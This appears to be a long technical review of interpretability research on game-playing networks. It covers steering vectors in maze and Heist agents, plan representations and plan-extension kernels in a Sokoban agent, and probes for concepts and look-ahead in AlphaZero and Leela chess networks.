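Under Turner's broader definition, an agent "wants" something if its network steers it there in certain situations. Any edit that stops the mouse from heading for the cheese then changes what the mouse wants, even if the edit works by hiding the cheese. This definition is consistent, but it makes the claim that the goal changed much weaker. Hiding a target from an agent gives a researcher less control than changing what the agent pursues, because the researcher has to know where the target is and hide it again whenever it moves.

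Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the top-right corner, and that the top-right vector raises this priority. The network could instead be responding as if a path to the corner had opened. Suppose an agent scores each square it can reach by adding its column and row numbers, plus 10 if the square has cheese. If the best square at the top right is (20, 12), with a score of 32, and the cheese is at (8, 15), with a score of 33, the agent goes to the cheese. If the agent then detects a path to (20, 20), which scores 40, it goes there instead, without any change in how it scores squares.

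On the starting square, detecting a path is enough to explain the effect, because adding u produces exactly the activations of the maze with the extra corridor. On other squares, either explanation could be right. Adding the vector in a maze that already has the corridor would help distinguish them. The mouse should still become more likely to go to the corner if the vector raises the priority of going there, but its behavior should change little if the vector only signals that a path is open.

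### Where the wrong direction appears

These edits don't explain why the mouse goes to the corner when it has detected cheese elsewhere. The study that found the direction channels, such as 121 for up and 73 for right, used an activation difference to identify important channels instead of adding it as a vector. When channel 73's activations were high at a decision square and the cheese was in the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, and the cheese was to the right each time. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse still went right in 98% of mazes, but the cheese was to the right in only 33%. The later layers therefore respond to the channel the same way in both cases, and the error must already be present in the channel's activations.

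Channel 121 has high values only around the mouse, whereas the cheese-tracking channels halfway through the network are active around the cheese. This difference may limit which layers the cheese vector works in. Turner tried it at every available layer and chose the one with the most interesting results. In the last convolutional layer, a vector computed with the mouse on its starting square would probably change activations around that square and have little effect once the mouse had moved.

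Setting channel 121 to zero helped the mouse find cheese in the bottom-right corner more often, but in 3.5% of the mazes the mouse missed cheese that it had found before the edit. Setting 16 important channels to zero at once in one maze changed the action probabilities considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. There may therefore be no single channel that researchers can edit to remove the preference for the corner.

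### From mazes to language models

The maze results made Turner more optimistic that the method would work on language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition. This technique subtracts a language model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from those on another, such as "Love", and adds a multiple of the difference while the model processes new text. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

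## An agent with several goals: keys, locks and a gem

The mouse looked for a single kind of object, and several channels in its network tracked where that object was. An agent that must collect several objects in order also has to track which one comes next. A master's thesis supervised by Jonathan Shock at the University of Cape Town, with a summary published in 2026, studied such an agent. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes master's research with Shock on the same subject. Paul Colognese and Narmeen Oozeer collaborated on an early version. The researchers found that the same channels respond to every object, and that adding one number to a whole layer could switch the agent from one key to another.

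### The game and the agent

The game is Heist, from the same Procgen suite as the mouse's maze. *EnvGen* (2024), which used Heist to test training levels designed by language models, explains the rules. A gem lies behind three coloured locks, which the agent must open in order with the blue, green and red keys. Only the gem earns a reward. Some levels have fewer keys, and in the simplest ones the agent can walk straight to the gem.

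The Cape Town agent has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's network. The researchers trained it for about 800 million steps on unlimited random levels, because a network this small did not learn a successful policy from the usual few hundred fixed levels. By the end it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10, so it almost always reached the gem.

### Four runs that differ in one object

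To find out how the network distinguishes the objects, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. They recorded the activations along the same walk once each with a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem. The walls and the agent's moves were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from the object.

At each step, they averaged every channel over all its cells, which gave four curves per channel, one for each object. In the channels where the objects made the most difference, the four curves rose and fell together at different heights. The average correlation between curves was 0.956 in the layer called conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. The researchers concluded that the network uses shared channels and that the level of activation indicates which object is present.

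The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Suppose that a channel's average at step t is

m(t) = a(t) + c,

where a(t) depends on the walls and the agent's position, and c depends only on the object. Adding a constant to a curve doesn't change its correlation with another curve, so any two of the four curves have a correlation of 1, whatever the values of c. This is also true of a channel that responds only to blue keys, with c = 0.5 for a blue key and c = 0 for everything else. High correlations are therefore what we should expect from shared channels and dedicated channels alike.

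The heights of the curves are more informative. In a dedicated channel, one curve would be separate and the other three would coincide, but the channels in the thesis have four separate curves.

In the first layer, however, the researchers did find specialised channels: five that detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five for red keys and three for the gem. So the network starts with something like the mouse's dedicated cheese channels and combines their signals in later layers.

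If the later layers do encode objects by level, a linear probe can still tell them apart. Suppose one activation x is 1 for a blue key, 2 for a green key, 3 for a red key and 4 for the gem. A probe that gives object k the score

k·x − k²/2

always picks the right one. At x = 2, for example, the four scores are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, so green wins. But such a network has no separate direction for "green". An edit that raises x by 1 turns blue into green, and one that raises it by 2 turns blue into red. In Othello-GPT, the direction of an edit determined what changed and the strength mostly determined whether the change took hold. In this example, the strength determines which object the network represents.

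### Probes for the target and the direction of movement

The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to identify the agent's current target and the direction it should move in. The results, in per cent, cover four convolutional layers (conv) and three fully connected ones (fc):

| Probe | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
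| Direction of movement | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The thesis interprets these figures as two stages of processing, in which the convolutional layers identify the goal and the fully connected layers turn it into a movement. The target scores fit this account better than the direction scores do. The direction score was already 63.6% at conv3a, less than four percentage points below its peak, and it fell in the next layer.

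The high scores for the target also need a baseline. All the keys are visible in the picture, and in a normal level the remaining keys determine the target. For example, if there is a blue key, the agent needs it next. A short program could get every case right, so the baseline score (Garg's "floor") is almost as high as the maximum (the "ceiling"). A probe that scores 99.3% may be detecting which keys remain, not which one the agent is pursuing. In mazes without locks, the agent sometimes goes for another object first, and the researchers could check whether the probe predicts these exceptions.

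The lowest scores are hard to believe. A probe on the whole first layer can use the channels that detect blue keys, red keys and the gem, and ignore the rest, so it should do much better than 20%, which the thesis treats as guessing. The single-channel scores may be somewhat inflated, since a detector for one object can often be right by predicting that the object is absent. Even so, a poorly trained probe seems a likelier explanation for the low scores than missing information.

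The last layer raises a similar problem. The thesis attributes the low scores there to the network compressing its activations into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. But a probe could use those action probabilities to predict the agent's next move, so if the direction labels were the agent's own moves, accuracy in this layer should have been near its highest, not 21.1%.

### Adding the same number everywhere

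The researchers then tried to change which object the agent pursued. They built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, and varied which object was in which arm. Although the agent could have gone straight to the gem for its reward, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time, apparently because it had learned the usual order so thoroughly.

The edit adds the same number c to every activation in a layer:

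h' = h + c·(1, 1, …, 1).

This directional intervention uses a very simple vector and requires neither a probe nor a pair of matched mazes. At conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent collect the green key first in 94% of trials. The best result for the red key was 52%, at an offset of −5.8. At extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could generally still find its way through the maze. The researchers also tried difference vectors and many other edits, all of which gave much less precise control.

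The offset is the same at every cell, so it can't mark a particular arm of the maze. The agent must still have used its other activations to find the green key. The cheese vector worked only when the cheese was near one place. The offset therefore comes closer than the cheese vector to changing what the agent pursues.

The offset may still work by stopping the network from detecting the blue key. The agent would then presumably go for the next object in its usual order, the green key. The researchers could test this by applying the same offset in a maze with only a blue key. An agent that still collected the key must have detected it.

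The effects in other layers are difficult to predict. At conv2a, offsets of about 0.3 in either direction were enough to steer the agent. An offset of +0.30 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials, and +0.40 sent it to the gem in 12.2%. Edits to the first layer sent it to the gem most often, in 50% of trials, compared with 3% at conv4a. The researchers suggest that an early edit can bypass the learned order because the network has not yet combined its information about the objects. They also acknowledge that they could not predict which offset would lead to which object. They found these values by trying many and reported the peak rates. Choosing the offset on one set of mazes and measuring its success on another would give a fairer estimate.

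### Negative activations in places still to visit

To investigate why the overall level of activation affects the choice of target, the researchers tracked the channels through whole games. The channels' average activations rose sharply whenever the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of one game to −0.8 at the end.

In maps of this channel, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that object moved close to zero. The thesis calls this spatial gating.

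On this account, a positive offset works because it makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This fits the result at +4.8. If so, larger offsets should lead to the red key and then the gem. At conv2a, the peaks for those two objects come in that order. But at conv4a, where the researchers mapped the negative regions, the red key required a negative offset, and hardly any offset led to the gem. The researchers are unsure why, and suggest the signal may somehow wrap around.

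They tested the mechanism more directly by setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the cross maze. The maze was unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere. In one example, they zeroed three of the four regions, including the one with the blue key, and the agent went to the green key in the fourth. In 100% of trials, the agent went to a region they had not zeroed.

The researchers next moved the objects between arms, and the agent avoided the zeroed regions whichever object was there. They also removed channels from the edit one by one to see how many were needed. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out every time. Leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%, depending on the channel.

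Zeroing gives better causal evidence than the offsets because zero is within the activations' normal range. It also helps decide between the thesis's two descriptions of the mechanism, which are that negative activations mark places worth visiting, or that they suppress future objectives until the agent should pursue them. If they suppressed objectives, zeroing a region should have ended the suppression and attracted the agent to the object there. The agent stayed away, which supports the first description.

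However, zeroing every activation in a region removes any mark there along with whatever the layer encodes about the object, including positive activations. An agent that could detect only one object would go to it, with or without spatial gating. A more precise test would zero only the negative activations, or replace the region's activations with those from the same corridor without an object. If the agent still went there after the replacement, the negative activations would have to mark the corridor itself and not just the object.

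### Single channels and sparse autoencoders

The researchers also edited one channel at a time, in a forked maze with all four objects at the ends of different arms. They set a single cell of the channel to a chosen value and recorded where the agent went. Different values in the same channel could send the agent to different objects, which fits the idea that a channel's activation level encodes an object's identity. But most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These edits show how the later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may have little to do with how the agent normally chooses a target.

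Similarly, even an offset that reliably changes the target might not act through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose one. During a game, channels change by different amounts in different places, while an offset changes them all equally.

Most of the results also come from one saved copy of the network. In copies from other points in training, the researchers again found negative activations in the regions the agent had yet to visit, but the roles of individual channels had changed. A list of the 13 channels that keep the agent out of a region may therefore be of little use even for the same network after more training.

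A channel that responds to all four objects could be mixing four separate features, as in superposition. To test this, the researchers trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a. Each autoencoder worked on one cell at a time and had four times as many features as its layer has channels. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a.

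The features behaved much like the original channels. A single feature could still redirect the agent to several objects, depending on its value. The researchers take this as evidence that the network encodes the objects by level, and that the shared channels are not just mixtures of four separate features.

An autoencoder's training objective does not reward splitting such a code into one feature per object. Suppose that object k changes the activations at its cell by aₖ·d, with the same direction d for every object. One feature with direction d can reconstruct all four cases by taking the strength aₖ, with a sparsity penalty of λ·aₖ. Four separate features, one per object, would all need the same direction d and would incur the same penalty.

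Too little pressure towards sparsity could produce the same result. With 32 channels, an autoencoder has 128 features, and it could reconstruct everything perfectly by using 64 of them to copy the positive and negative parts of each channel. Its features would then resemble the channels even if the network had a separate direction for each object. Counting the features active at each cell could rule this out, which the near-perfect reconstructions can't do. If only a few were active and they still responded to all four objects, the case for encoding by level would be much stronger.

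## A Sokoban agent: reading and editing plans

In Sokoban, one careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so a good player works out where the boxes will go before moving them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read planned routes from a Sokoban agent's activations, square by square, and changed the agent's route by adding probe vectors to those activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found individual channels that represent these routes and traced how the weights build them. It is less clear whether the network compares alternative plans or just extends routes until they connect.

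### The game and the agent

A level is an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by stepping onto its square. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses a little with every step.

Its network follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three convolutional layers, each with 32 channels whose cells correspond to squares of the board. Unlike the mouse's network, it has a memory. Each layer keeps two sets of activations, a cell state c and an output h, and updates them by

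c ← f·c + i·j,
h = o·tanh(c).

The layer computes f, i, j and o with convolutions over the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the preceding layer. The value f sets how much of the old cell state the layer keeps.

The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, so each move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. The results carry over to the next move. The network learned from rewards alone, over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. It then solved 97.3% of new levels.

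### Two facts about every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers ran each game to the end, then labelled its earlier boards according to what the agent went on to do.

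They trained linear probes on each layer's cell state after the last tick. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 activations at the square's own cell, and a 3×3 probe also receives those of the eight neighbouring cells. The baseline probes received the same patch of the raw board instead. Since most squares are "never" squares, the researchers averaged the F1 scores of the five values instead of reporting accuracy:

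| Fact and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push off the square, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push off the square, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input roughly doubles its scores on the raw board but raises its scores on the network's activations much less. The network therefore seems to store most of its information about a square's future at that square's own cell.

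The raw board is a weak baseline, though. Knowing whether a single square holds a wall or a box gives almost no information about direction, and even a 3×3 patch rarely includes both a box and its target. A stronger baseline would be a short program that sends every box to the nearest target by the shortest open route. It would get many arrows right in easy levels, and the probe's lead over it would show how much the network accounts for boxes blocking each other.

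Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a sequence of future actions. Probes on a whole layer predicted the actions up to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the plan is evidently organized by location rather than by time.

### From arrows to a route

Suppose a box is on C3 and its target is on B5, one row up and two columns to the right. If the network's plan follows the obvious route, the push probe gives "right" at C3, "right" at C4, "up" at C5 and "never" at B5. The agent has to get below the box to push it up from C5, so the other probe should give "right" at C3 and C4, "down" at D4, "right" at D5 and "up" at C5.

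Following the arrows gives a route for one box. The arrows don't show which box the agent will push first, and a square that two boxes will cross can hold only one arrow.

Across whole boards, the arrows in these maps mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some maps had an arrow missing or pointing the wrong way, more often in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes. Over successive ticks, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several growing at once.

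Some routes also changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the map after the first tick showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. After later ticks, the map showed a longer route instead. In another level, the map showed two boxes going to the same target, then changed to show a different target for the box that could go elsewhere. When the researchers put a new wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the route changed to use it in only three of the five examples shown. These levels were made by hand and chosen for illustration, so they don't show how often the network corrects itself.

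### Time to think

DRC agents solve more levels if researchers make them stand still at the start, which is why people first suspected that they plan. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 games. The probes' scores rose during the wait in all three layers, so the maps matched what the agent later did more closely.

They then built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target right away blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the examples the researchers show, a path grew backwards from the far end, and the arrow at the near box changed when the path reached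 the corridor's mouth.

A search working backwards would produce this. But any network of this kind might take longer to react to something far away, because a 3×3 convolution passes information only one square at a time. The changing maps are therefore better evidence than the delay.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their own DRC agent sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making the agent wait six steps removed about 75% of the circles that otherwise occurred early in a level. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then took the path it would have taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

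The push probe's F1 score also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60 at other times. This comparison is less convincing, because the plans were worse when circles began (51% against 68%) and had more room to improve. A retraining experiment avoids this problem by giving the network a waiting action with a smaller penalty than a move. The network replaced much of its circling with waiting, and the total number of circling and waiting steps stayed about the same.

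### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the maps, Bush and colleagues added unscaled probe vectors to the cell state at chosen squares of one layer. They built two kinds of level, each with a short and a long solution. In the first kind, the agent can reach the area with the boxes by either of two paths. They added the "never" vector to every square of the short path and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. In the second kind, three boxes stand next to targets and a fourth can reach its target by either of two routes. They added the push probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the fourth box's starting square. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, but stopped the direction edit once the agent entered the long path or pushed the box off its starting square.

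Each kind had 200 levels, made by turning and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, the researchers used vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Edited layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
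| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors clearly did better, but the random ones did surprisingly well. For the agent's path in layer 3, the five random probes succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. The intervention adds the same vector to every square of the short path, so perhaps anything that makes those squares look unusable can send the agent the other way.

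When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. The path edit therefore works largely by steering the agent away from the short path. The changes to the maps are harder to explain by this alone. In the examples shown, the researchers edited only the first square of the long route, but four steps later the probes showed that the network had filled in the rest.

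The 1×1 push probe was most accurate in layer 2, where it scored 0.93, compared with 0.87 in layer 3. Box edits still worked better in layer 3.

In another 200 levels with blocked-corridor traps, the agent solved none without waiting. Adding either the vector for stepping into the corridor or the vector for pushing the near box aside could make it solve them. In layer 2, the stepping vector worked very well and the pushing vector did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the pushing vector worked much better than the stepping one. These edits gave the agent part of the answer, so they show that it can use part of a plan inserted by hand. Random vectors are again an important control, because an edit could also help just by delaying the first push, which would give the agent time to think.

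### Harder levels, weaker control

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on standard hard levels instead of purpose-built ones. For a probe vector p, the researchers raised the score p·h to a chosen value α if it was lower:

h' = h + p·max(0, α − p·h)/‖p‖².

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. They edited only the current square of the box or agent, then checked whether the box or agent moved in the chosen direction.

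Box edits succeeded 49.3% of the time and agent edits 7.1%. Because the network tended not to make pushes that would obviously trap a box, the researchers also calculated a best case, which counts a position as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. By this measure, box edits succeeded 82.5% of the time and agent edits 20.7%.

Most of that rise could come from having three attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

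1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 0.87

for boxes and about 0.20 for the agent, close to the reported figures. The best case therefore adds little evidence that the network was avoiding traps.

The 7.1% and Bush and colleagues' 98.8% come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Bush and colleagues edited a whole path, at every step, in levels with two workable solutions. In a hard level, the agent often has a box to push, and the box's route then determines where the agent must go. Also, once the 2024 researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

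### Channels that hold a direction

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 output channels of the 2024 network instead of using probes, much as other researchers had found the mouse's cheese channels by eye. In 20 channels, a square was strongly active if the agent would later push a box off it in one particular direction. Ten more did the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". The other 37 hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

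Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network represent plans in which two boxes cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push, and a short-term channel takes it over once the earlier push is done.

In the 2024 study, sparse autoencoders did not improve on single channels. Every feature the researchers could interpret already had its own channel, and the autoencoder features for actions had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than those of single channels.

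To test whether the path channels serve as a memory for plans, the researchers erased what the channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

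They also edited the channels at 10,000 moves and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action. They compared the results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the whole board | 99.7 |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1 |
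| Box path channels only | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2 |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5 |
| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7 |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about plans, because those channels sit just before the output and editing them is almost the same as choosing the action directly. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes captured a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is large enough to support this for the agent's movements but not for boxes, where it is under four points and comes from tests on different sets of levels. A probe that can be used to redirect a box in 82.5% of positions has plainly captured something causal.

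### How the weights extend a route

Reading the plan from single channels has a further advantage, because one can then look up the weights that connect them. Take the channel for pushing boxes right, and let R(x) be its activation at square x of a row. In simplified form, each update is

R'(x) = R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + s(x).

A box pushed right from square x − 1 lands on square x, so the term with a extends a route forwards. The term with b extends it backwards, since a box that has to leave x + 1 must first get there from x. The researchers use the name "plan-extension kernels" for the small grids of weights that extend routes this way. The last term, s(x), is a signal from the board that starts routes near boxes and targets and is negative where routes must stop.

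Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 6, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 5. The board signal starts arrows at squares 1 and 5. The next update adds arrows at squares 2 and 4, and the one after that adds square 3, which joins the two halves. A negative signal at the target stops the route from extending past it. Other kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can turn. Their weights are smaller, which biases the network toward straight routes.

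The same kernels can also weaken a route that runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back along the route, weakening one arrow after another until an alternative can take over. To test this, the researchers found cases in 512 levels where an arrow had lost more than half its strength beside a negative cell, and they made that cell positive. The arrow then kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Setting the cell to zero would be a cleaner test, because making it positive both removes the negative signal and adds support for the arrow.

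When the short-term channels for two directions are both active at one square, they inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active.

The researchers also used their account to change the network's weights. On boards much larger than those in training, the arrows faded before the two halves of a route could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

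### Is this planning?

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They conclude that their agent meets all three conditions and that its method resembles a search from both ends. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the best. They found a plan that the network uses but no sign of such a search, and they have low confidence in this negative conclusion.

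The researchers looked for a place where the network assigns values to competing plans. Probes on a whole layer could predict the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Probes on single squares did worse, and the researchers could see no pattern of values for different plans. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to how much work a standard search program needed to solve it.

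On the weaker reading, the network applies local rules that extend arrows, cancel them at obstacles and keep whichever route connects first. In an experiment from the 2025 paper that supports this reading, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore usually takes short routes because they connect first, not because it compares lengths.

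However, breadth-first search also spreads outwards one square at a time and stops at the first connection, so following local rules doesn't disqualify the network from doing search. The main disagreement is about how much the network evaluates its plans. It rejects routes that run into walls, and in some examples it drops a route that conflicts with another box's. These are checks on whether a plan can work, and nobody has shown that the network ranks several workable plans by their results.

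Writing in a few arrows changes the rest of the route and what the agent does many steps later, and erasing the stored arrows makes it fail levels it would otherwise solve. These results rule out the weakest interpretation, that the arrows are a by-product of choosing moves one at a time. The plans are also long, as the 2024 push probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead, much further than the few moves of look-ahead that researchers have found in Leela, a chess network.

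In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and called the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the strength of an arrow acts as a learned estimate of value, but that strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. The order of pushes is often the hardest part of Sokoban, and what determines when the network switches from one box to another remains unexplained, as does much of its other behaviour.

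A more direct test of whether the network evaluates plans would be to write in a complete route that takes one box to its target but traps another, then stop editing. If the network erased such routes much more often than harmless ones of the same length, it would have to be predicting more than whether a box can follow the route.

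## Chess networks that are given the board

Karvonen's chess models had to infer the position from a written list of moves, whereas AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Maia-2 receive it directly as a stack of 8 × 8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands. Because the input already shows where the pieces are, researchers have probed these networks for facts that take some work to derive, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate or which move the player will make after the opponent's reply. All these facts follow from the position, so the most important baseline is the same probe applied to the raw input. Maia-2 also receives the players' ratings, and researchers have used it to study how a player's strength changes what the network represents and which moves it plays.

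### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network without the search to find out whether these activations encode concepts that human players use. They took some concepts, such as king safety and threats, from the scoring function of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

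They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, each block and each of many saved copies of the network from different points in training. The probes minimised

average squared error + λ·Σ|wᵢ|,

where the second term keeps most of the weights at zero. This design includes two baselines. A probe on "block 0" reads the raw input, and a probe on the copy from step 0 of training reads a network with random weights.

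For many concepts, both baselines scored low. Probe scores on the network began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The longer preprint from 2021 reports that, from step 64,000 onwards, the probe after ten blocks predicted Stockfish's overall score of the position with an R² above 0.75. The probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept improving through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead.

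The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated too favourably for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. The probe seems to have counted the capture in advance, whereas Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search rather than in its scoring function.

The method's main limit is that it finds correlations, so it can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues considered editing the activations, but warned that this could push the network into states that no real position produces. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looks for concepts that human players don't already have, whereas McGrath and colleagues probed for known ones.

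### The move after next in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a transformer version of its network, again without the search, works out later moves before choosing the present one. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each square of the board as a token with its own residual stream. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares involved in them.

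The paper counts each player's turn as one move. The first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's follow-up. In the paper's example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4.

Many positions don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles. They started with 900,000 from Lichess, each with a single winning line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or in which Leela gave one of those moves a probability below 50%. They also required the small network to find the opponent's reply, so that the line would be close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

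For activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that made Leela rate the correct move much lower but barely affected the small network. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered position into a run on the original, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)).

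At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to cut 50% to only 37%. Leela therefore stores something important on a square that matters only later in the line.

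To find out whether that something is the third move, the researchers trained a probe. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = h_y · (A·h₁),

where h_y is the activation vector at y, h₁ is the vector at the square where the first move lands, and A is a learned matrix. This is not strictly a linear probe, because it multiplies activations by other activations. In any one position, A·h₁ is a fixed vector and the probe reads along that direction, but the direction changes with the position. The probe therefore doesn't supply a single "third move" vector to add, as the Othello-GPT probes did for each disc.

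After layer 12, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% applies to puzzles Leela solves that have one nearly forced line, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary positions. The random network is also a weak baseline. It shows that the probe can't solve the puzzles by itself, but not how well someone could guess the third move from the board and the first move.

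*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for an image generator trained to draw its chess move. Probes on the generator's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the follow-up better than probes on a description of the board that included the correct first move. The study also left out the squares of earlier moves, so a probe couldn't succeed just by finding the mark the generator had drawn.

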